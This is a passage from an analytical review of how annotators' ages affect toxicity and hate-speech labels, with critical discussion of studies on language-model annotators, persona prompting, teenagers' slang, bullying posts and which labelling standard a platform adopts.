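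Differences in the number of ratings explain much of the rest. People in their twenties gave about seven ratings per statement, while those in their fifties gave about 1.6 for each statement they covered. Agreement within each group was the same, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. By a rough calculation, if both groups held identical views, the noisier averages would reduce Perspective's correlation from 0.34 with the younger group to about 0.27 with the older one. The actual correlation with the older group was 0.26. For GPT-4, the expected correlation with the older group is 0.33 and the actual one is 0.25, a gap that could easily be due to chance. DynaHate's labels matched the ratings of people in their fifties slightly better than this calculation predicts, even though most of the dataset's annotators were between 18 and 29.

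The figures for people aged 60 and over are unreliable because they rest on so few ratings. The correlation between GPT-4 and people in their seventies was 0.85, the highest for any age band, but it comes from 24 ratings, perhaps by two or three people. For people in their sixties, the correlation was −0.1, from 19 ratings.

The website may also have shifted volunteers' ratings towards the model's. After each rating, it showed them how an AI system and other people from their country had answered. Volunteers who saw that the system disagreed with them might have adjusted their later answers. If some age groups did this more than others, their correlations with the model would be higher even if the groups' initial views were the same.

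### Language models as annotators

Researchers and platforms now also use general-purpose language models to label comments. These models have no single pool of annotators whose ages an auditor could check. They were trained on text and then on people's judgements of their answers, and those people may also have been a skewed group.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) is the most recent audit to include age. It compares 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN with eight language models' ratings of the same comments. For each age group, the error is the difference between the model's average rating and the average human rating, in percentage points. The table gives this error for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is no longer a current model, under three kinds of prompt.

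| Prompt | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–49 | Aged 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
| Instructions with a few rated examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Instructions to answer as the rater (persona) | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The error is largest for people over 50 with every prompt. When the model has only the instructions, their error is about twice as large as the error for people under 35. The same three prompts also produce their largest errors for people over 50 on POPQUORN's politeness ratings. This looks like the clearest evidence so far that a language model represents older people badly.

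The sample makes that conclusion doubtful. Pei and Jurgens matched POPQUORN's raters to the US population by age and sex, yet only about 11% of the 1,000 sampled offensiveness ratings came from people over 50, and about 72% came from women. A random draw from the full set would hardly ever be this unbalanced. POPQUORN's raters judged 50 comments each, so if the sample kept most of each rater's ratings together, the roughly 108 ratings from people over 50 may come from two or three people. Repeating the analysis on the full dataset would settle this without new human ratings.

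These older raters may also have been unusually lenient. If GPT-5.2 was too strict for everyone, its error would be largest for the most lenient group. One of the audit's examples fits this explanation, since raters aged 18–29 gave a comment calling women's studies "dumb" the highest offensiveness rating, while most of those over 50 gave it the lowest. In POPQUORN as a whole, however, people over 60 gave the highest ratings on average. This explanation is a guess, because the audit does not report whether the model's ratings were too high or too low.

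Mehrotra and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on three other datasets. They ran 21 tests for differences in its error rate between groups of annotators, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. On sarcasm, for example, its error rate ranged from 24% to 31% across age groups. But the two datasets with recorded ages concerned irony and sarcasm. On the third, which concerned hate speech, they compared Muslim immigrants in the UK with other annotators. These results therefore do not show whether the model treats age groups evenly when it judges offence.

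### Correcting the labels with a few human ratings

A researcher who finds such an error does not have to discard the model's labels. Mehrotra and colleagues build on a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human ratings to estimate how far the model is off. In its simplest form, the estimate for an age group is

model's average over all comments + average of (human rating − model's rating) over the comments that people rated.

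Suppose a model labels 60% of all comments in a dataset offensive. The researcher asks people over 50 to rate a random sample of 100 comments from the dataset, and the share they label offensive is 28 percentage points lower than the model's share for the same sample. Subtracting 28 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 32% for over-50s. This estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, although a poor model makes it less precise.

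Correcting GPT-5.2 with 200 human ratings reduced its average error across the age groups from about 20 points to 3.9. Mehrotra and colleagues then allocated more of the 200 ratings to groups for which the model seemed least accurate. This raised the number of ratings from people over 50 from 22 to about 26 and reduced the error for that group from 5.6 points to 5.2, but the average across age groups rose to 6.0. The correction itself made much more difference than the reallocation. With only 20 trials and so few older raters, the improvement for over-50s is too small to mean much.

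The method estimates the average rating a group would give a collection of comments. A platform cannot use it to predict how older users would judge a particular comment, which is what a moderation system has to decide.

### Telling a model how old to be

Persona prompting looks like a much cheaper solution. The prompt describes a person, for example a 67-year-old woman with a college degree, and asks the model to answer as she would. If the model has learned how people of different ages talk and what upsets them, its answers could stand in for those of the older annotators a pool lacks.

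Compared with the instructions alone, the persona barely changed GPT-5.2's error, reducing it by about one percentage point for the two younger groups and increasing it by half a point for over-50s. Showing the model a few rated examples helped more in every age group. Some other models became far worse with a persona, as the table shows, with errors again in percentage points.

| Model | With rated examples | With a persona |
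|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 64.3 |
| Mistral Large | 34.1 | 68.7 |

The persona probably changed how these models used the rating scale, or their threshold for labeling anything offensive. An error of 50 or 60 points is too large to come from a small error in estimating what older people find offensive.

Results for sexist tweets are similar but less pronounced. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) used the EXIST data to estimate that annotators' demographics explained about 8% of the variation in labels, while the content of the tweet mattered most. Age can account for only part of that 8%, so including it in even a perfect persona would help little. They also found that simple personas often failed to bring the models closer to human labels and sometimes made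 them worse.

Other studies have also found that personas often do no better than a generic prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues cite several, including Sun, Pei and colleagues' *Sociodemographic Prompting Is Not Yet an Effective Approach* (2025). However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites Hu and Collier as finding that adding personas to prompts significantly improved accuracy.

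Most of these personas combine age with other traits, so a failure could come from how the model handles gender or ethnicity. A better test would change only the stated age and compare real ages with shuffled ones, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with their age layers.

*SIMBENCH*, a large benchmark by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), separates age from other traits, though it covers survey opinions rather than offence. Language models had to predict how a group's answers to a question would split, for example 30% for one option and 70% for another. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that every option is equally popular. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points (with a margin of error of 0.85) when the target changed from the general population to a particular age group, and by 9.9 points when it changed to a group defined by how religious its members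 were.

The models predicted age groups' answers nearly as well as the general population's, even on questions chosen because groups disagreed about them. This does not show that stating an age improves their predictions. To test that, the researchers would have to check whether the answers of people over 65 are closer to the model's prediction for that group than to its prediction for the general population.

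Hu and colleagues also found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant improved its predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion was evenly split. Opinion is evenly split on borderline comments, and majority voting can widen small age gaps on them. A language model may therefore be least reliable on the comments where annotators' ages matter most.

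### Audits that left age out

Two large audits of language models as annotators had age data but did not analyze it. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) combined about 220,000 ratings from five datasets, including POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, to compare how well GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash matched annotators of different genders and ethnicities. All five datasets record age, but the researchers preferred traits that the datasets code in the same way and whose groups are large enough to compare. Both reasons are fair. D3CODE and POPQUORN, for example, divide ages so differently that merging them would lose detail, and groups of older annotators are usually small.

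Brown and colleagues tested three models for gender, race and education bias on four sets of ratings. They say they chose these traits because the datasets included them and earlier research had found related biases. That does not explain why they left out age, which POPQUORN, NLPositionality and Wikipedia Detox all record. They conclude that researchers who use language models as annotators need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. The estimated probabilities of agreement, which stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, support this conclusion for the traits they tested, but the study provides no evidence about age.

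Both audits give reasons to be careful with any future result on age. Brown and colleagues found that the models matched white annotators better in POPQUORN and non-white annotators better in NLPositionality. All three models tended to favor the same group within a dataset, which suggests that the pattern comes more from the annotators or the comments than from the models. Alipour and colleagues found only one difference that held across their datasets, which was that models matched Black annotators less closely than white ones. An age gap found only in POPQUORN, like the one for GPT-5.2, could easily disappear in another dataset.

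Alipour and colleagues also found that gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model agreed with an annotator. A regression on those traits alone had a pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, of 0.015. Adding the comment's difficulty, the annotator's strictness and how closely the annotator agreed with their own group raised it to 0.213. Alipour and colleagues treat the three added variables as confounders, which makes sense for difficulty but is riskier for strictness. If age groups differ in strictness, holding it constant would hide part of the age difference, much as controlling for harassment may have done in the survey by Kumar and colleagues.

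Testing age in these studies would need no new ratings. Brown and colleagues already have labels from three models for comments rated by people of known age, so they could add age to the same regression. They could run it with and without a control for strictness, and count both annotators and ratings in each age band.

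## Users whom annotator pools leave out: minors and older adults

Children and teenagers use many of the services that toxicity classifiers moderate, but they label almost none of the training data. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, 2026) describes a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, a substantial portion of them underage. Giorgi and colleagues counted no children, 201 teenagers and only 436 seniors (5.5%) among the 7,907 annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus who gave their age. The teenagers were presumably 18 or 19, because Mechanical Turk, where the annotators worked, accepts only adults.

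### Why minors rarely label data

Most large toxicity datasets come from crowdsourcing marketplaces, so an adults-only rule there keeps minors out. Researchers who recruit minors directly usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's. They also have to justify showing children abusive material, even though many of those children already see it online.

Asking parents for permission can also affect who takes part. Those whose child has been badly bullied may be the most likely to refuse, which would leave out some of the children with the most experience of abuse. Open websites reach younger people more easily. In the hate speech test by Santy and colleagues, volunteers aged 10–20 gave about a third of the ratings, but that age band includes both children and adults.

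*Offline and Online Risk Expriences of Youth* (2024) reports that young people interact very differently in public and private spaces, and most toxicity datasets contain only public posts. Even if teenagers labelled these posts, the labels would cover only part of what they encounter.

### Testing adults and language models on current slang

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, tested how well different groups understood 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha (people born from 2010 onwards). Mehta belongs to that generation and was a middle school student. The expressions came from gaming platforms (42), social media (34) and video platforms (24).

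The study tested 24 people aged 11–14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators who had worked on platforms for young people, and four language models that have since been superseded. Each had to say what an expression meant, how its meaning changed with the setting, and whether it could be harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Aged 11–14 | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
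|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Setting | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Possible harm | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

Parents and moderators usually knew roughly what an expression meant but recognised little more than a third of the possible harms. They did worse on newer language. Parents understood 31% of expressions less than three months old, and moderators knew the current use of only 28% of acronyms whose meaning had changed, such as "kys", which now urges someone to kill themselves.

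The gap between young people and adults is probably real, but the study's design exaggerates it. Mehta and Giunchiglia took the correct answers from young people's own interpretations, apparently those of the same 24 participants they tested, who had also explained the expressions in focus groups. Scores much below 100% would have been surprising. The young participants also saw screenshots from the platforms, while parents and moderators answered an online questionnaire that may have given them less context.

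Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Claude recognised 76% of direct risks such as open bullying, 49% of masked ones and 42% of those caused by a change in an expression's meaning. Its overall score of 42.3% would be possible only if nearly all the expressions were of the last kind. The study also reports that 76% of its 24 young users were reluctant to discuss worrying interactions with their parents, but no whole number of people out of 24 gives that figure (18 is 75% and 19 is 79%). Some participants may have skipped the question. Small differences, such as the three points between parents and moderators, are not worth interpreting.

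Newer models probably interpret more of these 100 expressions correctly, partly because people have had longer to write about them online. A fair test of a current model would use slang that appeared after its training data ended.

### Missing a threat and flagging harmless banter

An annotator who doesn't know the slang can make two opposite mistakes, one of which is to miss abuse. "Is it acoustic" looks like a harmless question, but young people use it as an insult that plays on "autistic". The models in the study treated it as neutral.

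The other mistake is flagging friendly talk. In one exchange that Mehta and Giunchiglia collected, gamers say "let him cook" about a player who is building so well that he might win a tournament. In another, they use the same words to mock someone who thinks he can win a one-on-one fight. An annotator who has only seen the mocking use might label both as harassment.

Suppose 1,000 messages contain the phrase and 50 of them are mocking. An annotator who always reads it as praise misses all 50, while one who always reads it as mockery flags 950 harmless messages. Someone who judges each kind correctly 90% of the time catches 45 of the mocking messages but still flags 95 harmless ones, because praise is much more common. Lowering a classifier's threshold would catch more mockery but also hide more praise. Reducing both errors requires better information, such as the rest of the conversation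 or labels from people who use the phrase.

The slang study provides much more evidence about missed abuse than about false alarms. Its prompt asked models to "identify any potential safety concerns or harmful interpretations" of an expression, without any surrounding conversation. This encourages models to find harm, so a model that found it in every expression could do well.

Mehta and Giunchiglia report a false positive rate 23% higher for expressions common among minority youth, but they don't give the rate for other expressions. If that rate were 10%, the rate for the minority youth expressions would be 12.3%, or 33% if they meant percentage points. They also don't report how often adults or models mistook harmless banter for abuse overall.

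### Outsiders of the same age also miss bullying

A teenager who receives a cruel message differs from an adult annotator in more than age, because the teenager also knows who sent it and what happened before. In *You Don't Know How I Feel*, Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021) studied this difference in knowledge using posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app where about 70% of users are between 15 and 24. Users choose a category for each post they write, and the researchers treated this choice as the insider's judgement.

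The researchers took 1,200 posts whose authors had chosen the category "Bullying" and 200 each from "Mental Health", "Family", "Friends" and "Relationships". They left out posts that contained the word "bully" or a variant of it, since these would have been too easy to classify. Five undergraduates, the outsiders, assigned each post to one of the five categories. They disagreed on 352 posts and settled those in a two-hour discussion. They labeled 535 posts as bullying, fewer than half as many as the posts' authors had.

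Age is unlikely to explain this gap, because the undergraduates were in the same age range as TalkLife's main users. They had also experienced bullying or read other people's accounts of it. A platform that hired young annotators could therefore still miss much of what its young users consider bullying. If teenage victims and adult annotators disagree, researchers should not assume that age is the reason.

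Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new posts, half of which the researchers had categorized as "Bullying". The table shows results for one type of model, logistic regression, averaged over two training sets.

| Result on new posts | Trained on authors' categories | Trained on undergraduates' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying posts found | 72% | 29% |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 49% | 9% |
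| All posts classified correctly | 61% | 60% |

The classifier trained on authors' categories found far more of the bullying posts, but it also flagged about half of the non-bullying posts. Since the two classifiers were almost equally accurate overall, they seem to differ mainly in how readily they flag a post. Moving the second classifier's threshold might close much of the gap. The test also favours the first classifier, because the authors' categories are used as the correct answers.

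An author may file a post under "Bullying" without judging that bullying took place. One post said that a short skirt doesn't give anyone permission to touch the person wearing it. It mentioned no incident, but its author filed it under "Bullying"; the classifier trained on the undergraduates' labels did not classify it as bullying. Kim and colleagues suggest that the author may have had a past experience in mind. That is plausible, but the author may also have thought that the category was the best place for general advice.

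Most of these posts also describe bullying rather than being examples of it, so the study is better evidence about how to find young people who need help than about which comments to remove.

### Older annotators and younger commenters

Annotators' ages matter in a different way when researchers compare how much abuse each age group writes. For *Mapping Toxic Comments Across Demographics*, Fillies, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) worked with funk, a German public broadcasting network for people aged 14–29. They used a list of toxic words to select comments that viewers had left on its Instagram, TikTok and YouTube channels in 2023. Three researchers labelled 3,024 comments. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then learned from those labels and labelled another 30,024.

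The ages in this dataset are rough estimates for the commenters, not the annotators. Instagram shows a channel what share of its followers falls into each age band, and YouTube does the same for views. Funk used these shares to calculate an average age for each channel, which then applied to every comment there. If half of a channel's audience were 18–24 and half 25–34, the average would be about 25, and comments by a 15-year-old and a 50-year-old would both count as coming from a 25-year-old.

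TikTok provided no ages, so the age comparison covers about 2,000 of the human-labelled comments. The table shows the main results, with the number of comments in each group calculated from the published percentages. A comment could have several labels. "Devaluation" means belittling a person or group.

| Channel's average age | Comments | Not toxic | Insults | Devaluation | Disinformation | Threats |
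|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or under | 470 | 84.3% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 31–35 | 922 | 80.3% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Over 35 | 619 | 82.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

Comments on the channels with the youngest audiences were the least likely to be toxic, though only by a few percentage points. Fillies and colleagues conclude that younger users tend to use direct insults, but the share of insults was almost the same in every group. They also mention that threats were slightly more common in the youngest group, but that figure comes from only six comments.

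The differences between the groups were statistically significant overall (p = 0.005), but the test treats every comment as independent. Because age varies only between channels, the test probably overstates the evidence, as the first analysis of POPQUORN did. Differences in topic could also be responsible, as Fillies and colleagues acknowledge. A channel about politics, for example, might have an older audience and also attract more disinformation, regardless of who comments. The larger set labelled by the model shows a similar pattern, but it comes from only 46 channels.

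The three annotators were between 29 and 45, while funk aims at people aged 14–29. If they missed insults in young people's slang, the younger channels would appear to contain fewer insults than they do. The annotators could research unfamiliar terms and met every two weeks to discuss difficult comments. This would help with words they recognized as unfamiliar, but not with ordinary phrases that had acquired new meanings. Their agreement was fairly good (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.64), but three people of similar age could all make the same mistake.

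Annotators might label similar shares of two age groups' comments toxic even if they misjudge one group's comments far more often. Suppose that 20% of older people's comments and 20% of younger people's comments are toxic, as judged by people of the commenter's own age. Annotators catch 90% of the toxic comments by older people and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. For younger people, they catch only 70% and wrongly flag 6%. They would label 19.6% of older people's comments toxic and 18.8% of younger people's, even though they miss toxic comments and wrongly flag harmless ones three times as often for younger people.

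A model trained on such labels would probably repeat the mistakes on a larger scale. GPT-4o-mini labelled the 30,024 comments in under eight hours for about $4, so copying three people's judgements ten times over costs very little. Asking some of funk's teenage viewers to relabel a few hundred comments would show whether the annotators had misread them. The commenters' ages would still be approximate, but comparing the annotators would not depend on them.

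### Older annotators and abuse about age

No age rule keeps older adults out of annotator pools, but they are still scarce there. They are also scarce in image data. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) examined 92 datasets of face images in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* and found only five with anyone over 65. Only 26% of the datasets had any information about age, so some of the others may have included older people without recording their age.

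In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Giorgi and colleagues did find a difference between older and younger annotators. They compared pairs of people who had labelled the same post, one from a given group and one from outside it. Their measure of bias intensity is

I = (pairs where the group's member was stricter − pairs where the other person was stricter) / (all pairs that disagreed).

A value of 1 means the group's member was always stricter when the pair disagreed, and −1 means the member was always more lenient. Teenagers and young adults were generally more lenient than other annotators, while middle-aged people and seniors were stricter. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that younger people may be more used to toxic language on social media.

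This is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found for toxicity. It is also less certain than it looks, because one person's labels appear in many pairs and the significance test doesn't seem to account for this. Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed part of the same corpus and found that older people were stricter only if they were liberal.

The corpus contains little abuse aimed at people because of their age. Annotators recorded whom each post targeted, and age accounts for 3,522 of about 229,000 target labels (1.5%), compared with 67,625 for race and 51,325 for gender. Only 500 labels are for seniors, fewer than the 642 for children or the 935 for young adults.

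Giorgi and colleagues report that seniors differed considerably from other annotators when judging hate aimed at seniors. But seniors made up only 5.5% of the annotators. If they gave the same share of the 500 labels on this kind of hate, the result comes from about 28 labels, which is too few to show whether older people take abuse about age more seriously than younger people do. Some of the older people in Ofcom's 2016 focus groups disliked insults about age, but only mildly.

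Yu and colleagues found a similar shortage in other datasets. Few of the 492 datasets in their review set out to cover hate about age, while 38% covered race and 35% gender. They also searched 15 widely used English datasets for words associated with different targets of hate. About 2% of the hateful items contained a word from the age list, compared with 22% for gender. The 2% is only a rough estimate, because the researchers checked a few matches by hand and found that the age list worked poorly. Such a list can count uses of "old" that don't refer to anyone's age and miss ageist insults that don't mention age.

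Abuse about age may be rare on the sites that researchers collect from, especially if few older people use them. Dataset builders who don't look for it will also collect less of it, and young annotators may not recognise it. The available counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A classifier could fail badly on this kind of abuse without its overall scores showing it. If 1.5% of the hateful comments in a test set were about age, missing all of them would lower the share of hateful comments the classifier caught by just 1.5 percentage points. Developers would notice the failure only if they tested these comments separately, which requires a few hundred examples.

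The closest evidence on how models treat language about age comes from sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative. *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz et al., 2019) tested 15 sentiment models and found significant age bias in many of them. For example, a model with this bias might score a sentence about an old man lower than the same sentence about a young man.

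A toxicity classifier with a similar bias might flag an older person's harmless remark about being old. Díaz and colleagues reduced the bias by changing a model's training data, and the same approach might work for toxicity. But they studied the words in the text, not who labelled it, so their results don't show whether older annotators would have prevented the bias.

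## Whose judgement should set the label

When younger and older annotators disagree, a platform has to choose a standard for the labels. The four serious candidates are the general public, the service's own users, the people a comment targets, and a written policy that trained annotators apply. The written policy is probably best for most moderation decisions, but age can still affect the labels because somebody has to write the policy and annotators must use their own judgement wherever it is vague.

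### The case for and against each standard

If a platform follows the general public, nobody's taste gets extra weight. Ofcom's surveys work roughly this way, with adults of all ages rating what audiences should have to accept. The main objection is that a majority can outvote the people who are harmed. If a slur hurts only a group that makes up 2% of adults, most people in a perfectly representative sample may still find it acceptable.

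This standard is also expensive to apply to each comment. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that it takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators per item to represent opinion accurately. Even with 100 annotators, the margin of error on a comment that splits people evenly is about plus or minus ten percentage points.

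A service's users are easier to justify as judges because they live with the results and know the local slang. But a vote among current users leaves out anyone who has left. If abuse has driven older people off a forum, the users who remain will tend to approve of the abuse, and no older users will be left to object.

The people a comment targets bear most of the harm and often know things that outsiders don't. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to capture their judgements. They started with 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, which include Muslims, Black people and women but no group defined by age. They then used a language model to write conversations around many of the posts, which brought the total to 6,822 items. Three members of the targeted group and three other people rated how toxic each item would be to that group.

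The panel of group members and the panel of outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw harm where group members did not more often than the reverse, except in posts about Asian people. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the small size of the panels. Individual annotators agreed so weakly (Krippendorff's alpha ran from 0.30 to 0.47) that, by a rough calculation, two panels of three people from the same group would disagree on a fifth to a quarter of the posts.

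Suvarna and colleagues also trained a language model on each set of labels and tested it against the group members' judgements. Its accuracy was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 72.3% on outsiders' labels and 74.9% on a majority vote of both. The test favours members' labels because it also uses them as the correct answers. Even so, the difference between members' labels and the mixed vote is about two of the 669 test posts, so a mixed panel may serve targeted groups nearly as well as a panel drawn only from them.

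This standard is hard to apply to age. Most abuse isn't about anyone's age, so for most comments there is no age group to consult. When a comment does target an age group, its members may not object much, as Ofcom's 2016 study found with insults about older people.

### Written policies and trained annotators

Röttger and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines, consider neither better in general. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful, while prescriptive labels suit a company that has to enforce a policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets that serve neither purpose because their instructions are too loose to enforce a rule and they have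 too few annotators to survey opinion.

The best argument for a written policy is that people can read it before they post and dispute it afterwards. They can't do that with the average opinion of five anonymous crowd workers. A policy also makes mistakes easier to find, because when annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear. Under descriptive annotation, annotators who disagree might simply have different opinions.

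Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 to show how much instructions matter. All the annotators labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

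Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their personal opinions, and disagreements in both groups tended to be about the same tweets. Many toxicity datasets give annotators only a sentence or two of definition, so their labels may still reflect the annotators' own tastes, including any that differ by age, even if they appear to follow a rule. Detailed guidelines should narrow an age gap along with other differences of opinion, but groups of 20 are far too small to test that.

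The main objection is that a policy moves the choice between age groups to an earlier stage, when the guidelines are written. If everyone who wrote the guidelines was 30, close agreement among annotators would show only that they had understood what 30-year-olds wanted. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point about marginalised people, whose views a company can easily overlook when it picks the one belief to enforce. Guidelines also never cover everything. Even the 300 pages of instructions for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 leave some cases to personal judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a varied group of annotators even when the instructions discourage subjectivity.

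A platform can combine the two methods by surveying people of all ages about a few hundred difficult examples, using the answers to write or revise its policy, and then training annotators to apply that policy. Age balance is affordable in the survey because a few hundred examples can each have a hundred raters.

### One comment under the four standards

The tweet about a "weirdo making memes" shows how the standards can differ. Suppose again that 60% of people under 35, 50% of those aged 35–54 and 40% of those over 55 would call it toxic.

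| Standard | Share calling it toxic | Label |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, by census age shares | 49% | Not toxic, barely |
| Users of a young service (75% under 35, 20% aged 35–54, 5% over 55) | 57% | Toxic |
| Users of an older service (10%, 30%, 60%) | 45% | Not toxic |
| People like the target, if they are mostly under 35 | Nearly 60% | Toxic |
| Policy against all personal insults | – | Toxic |
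| Policy against attacks on protected groups only | – | Probably not toxic |

The public is split too evenly for its answer to be of much use as a label. Confirming that the true figure is 49% and not 51% would take nearly 10,000 raters for one tweet. A platform that wants to follow the public would do better to record the percentage and treat such comments as undecided.

The target's judgement is hard to define for this tweet. The author insulted one person, not a group, so "people like the target" could mean people who make memes, people who never served in the armed forces, or people with a mental illness, whom the word "lunatic" might offend. Each choice would produce a panel with a different mix of ages. ModelCitizens avoids this because every post already came with a named target group.

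Annotators' ages matter much less under either policy, because someone who finds the tweet mild can still see that "weirdo" is an insult. The label depends on how the policy is worded, and older and younger people might well want different wording.

### What is different about age

A skew towards young annotators might be easier to defend than a skew towards white ones, because anyone who lives long enough passes through every adult age group, while few people change ethnicity. Someone whose judgement is overruled at 60 may have had it followed at 25.

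That defence works only if people's judgements change with age itself. Labels from people in their twenties would then keep matching the judgements of people in their twenties, so they would reflect each generation's views while it was young. If people instead keep the norms of their youth, a dataset that young adults labelled in 2021 reflects one generation's standards, and later generations have no say until someone collects new labels. Surveys can't fully separate these two explanations. In either case, people who are 75 today never had a say as young adults, because no such classifiers existed then.

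Age also makes labels go out of date in a way that other traits don't. A person who was 33 when they rated comments for Kumar and colleagues in 2021 is now about 38. A researcher adjusting those ratings to match today's population would use the person's age at the time of rating if judgements depend on how old people are, or their current age if judgements depend on when people were born.

If attitudes have changed across a whole society, as they seem to have in New Zealand towards a common slur for gay men, no adjustment of old ratings can reproduce the change. A platform could instead have a few hundred old items relabelled every couple of years and replace the dataset when the new labels drift from the old ones.

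Finally, a service's users can be much younger or older than the public. Most of TalkLife's users are teenagers or young adults, so annotators matched to the census would be less like them than an ordinary crowdsourcing pool, which would still be too old. For a neighbourhood forum with mostly retired users, both groups of annotators would be too young. Whether an annotator pool is representative therefore depends on whom the platform has chosen it to represent.

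### Three possible harms

An age skew among annotators could cause more of one group's comments to be wrongly removed, give one group less protection from abuse, or shut a group out of deciding the labels. Researchers have measured some of these harms much more than others.

*Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence about wrongful removals. The researchers trained four hate speech classifiers on existing datasets and compared their errors on tweets by younger and older users. They used software to estimate users' ages from profile photos and split the users at the median age, which was 29 for the English tweets.

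Their measure adds up how far each group's false positive rate (the share of harmless tweets that the classifier flags) is from the overall rate. With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, so the sum equals the gap between them. The table gives this gap in percentage points for English.

| Classifier | Age | Gender | Race | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
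| Convolutional network | 8.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Recurrent network | 11.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Among the four traits, age produced the largest gap for the three classifiers that worked well. BERT appears fairer, but it classified only 70.5% of tweets correctly, and 63% were harmless, so it probably flagged too few tweets for a gap to appear. With thousands of harmless tweets in the test set, the age gaps are too large to be due to chance. They were larger in Italian, at 19 to 21 points for the same three kinds of classifier.

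Huang and colleagues don't report which age group had more false positives, so we can't tell from the result whether classifiers treat older or younger people worse. The photo-based ages also contain errors, and in a small check of English-speaking users they matched human judgement 86% of the time. Such errors usually make the difference between groups look smaller, so the real difference may be larger.

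The result also doesn't show that the annotators' ages caused the gap. Younger and older authors may write different kinds of harmless tweets, some of which are easier to mistake for hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found a similar problem in comparisons between the groups that sentences mention. One language model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of its 13 mistakes on those statements involved reclaimed slurs, which were tested for only some groups. When researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the gaps in false positives shrank towards zero.

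If young people swear more in harmless tweets, a classifier that overreacts to swearing will remove more of those tweets, regardless of who labelled its training data. This would harm young authors in the same way as biased labelling, but to fix it a platform would need to add examples of friendly swearing rather than recruit different annotators.

Evidence of unequal protection is thinner. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Giorgi and colleagues found that young adults made up 62.8% of the annotators who gave their age but only 26.6% of the labels for targeted age groups. Seniors made up 14% of those labels and children 18%, though few annotators were seniors and none were children. This mismatch is a reason to suspect a problem, but measuring the harm would require checking how often a classifier misses abuse aimed at each age group, and no one seems to have done this yet. The slang study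 by Mehta and Giunchiglia comes closest, but it didn't test classifiers trained on adults' labels.

Exclusion from the decision is the easiest harm to document, because doing so requires only the annotators' ages. Minors label almost nothing, and people over 65 label very little. Whether this exclusion is a harm in itself is a matter of opinion. Someone who cares only about results will say it harms nobody if adding older annotators would leave every label the same, but finding that out requires having older annotators label at least one sample.

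### Giving older raters more weight

A dataset that has too few older raters may still be usable. Survey researchers routinely give more weight to the answers of people whom their sample lacks, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted this for annotation. Each rater in a group receives the weight

w = P / S,

where P is the group's share of the population and S is its share of the pool.

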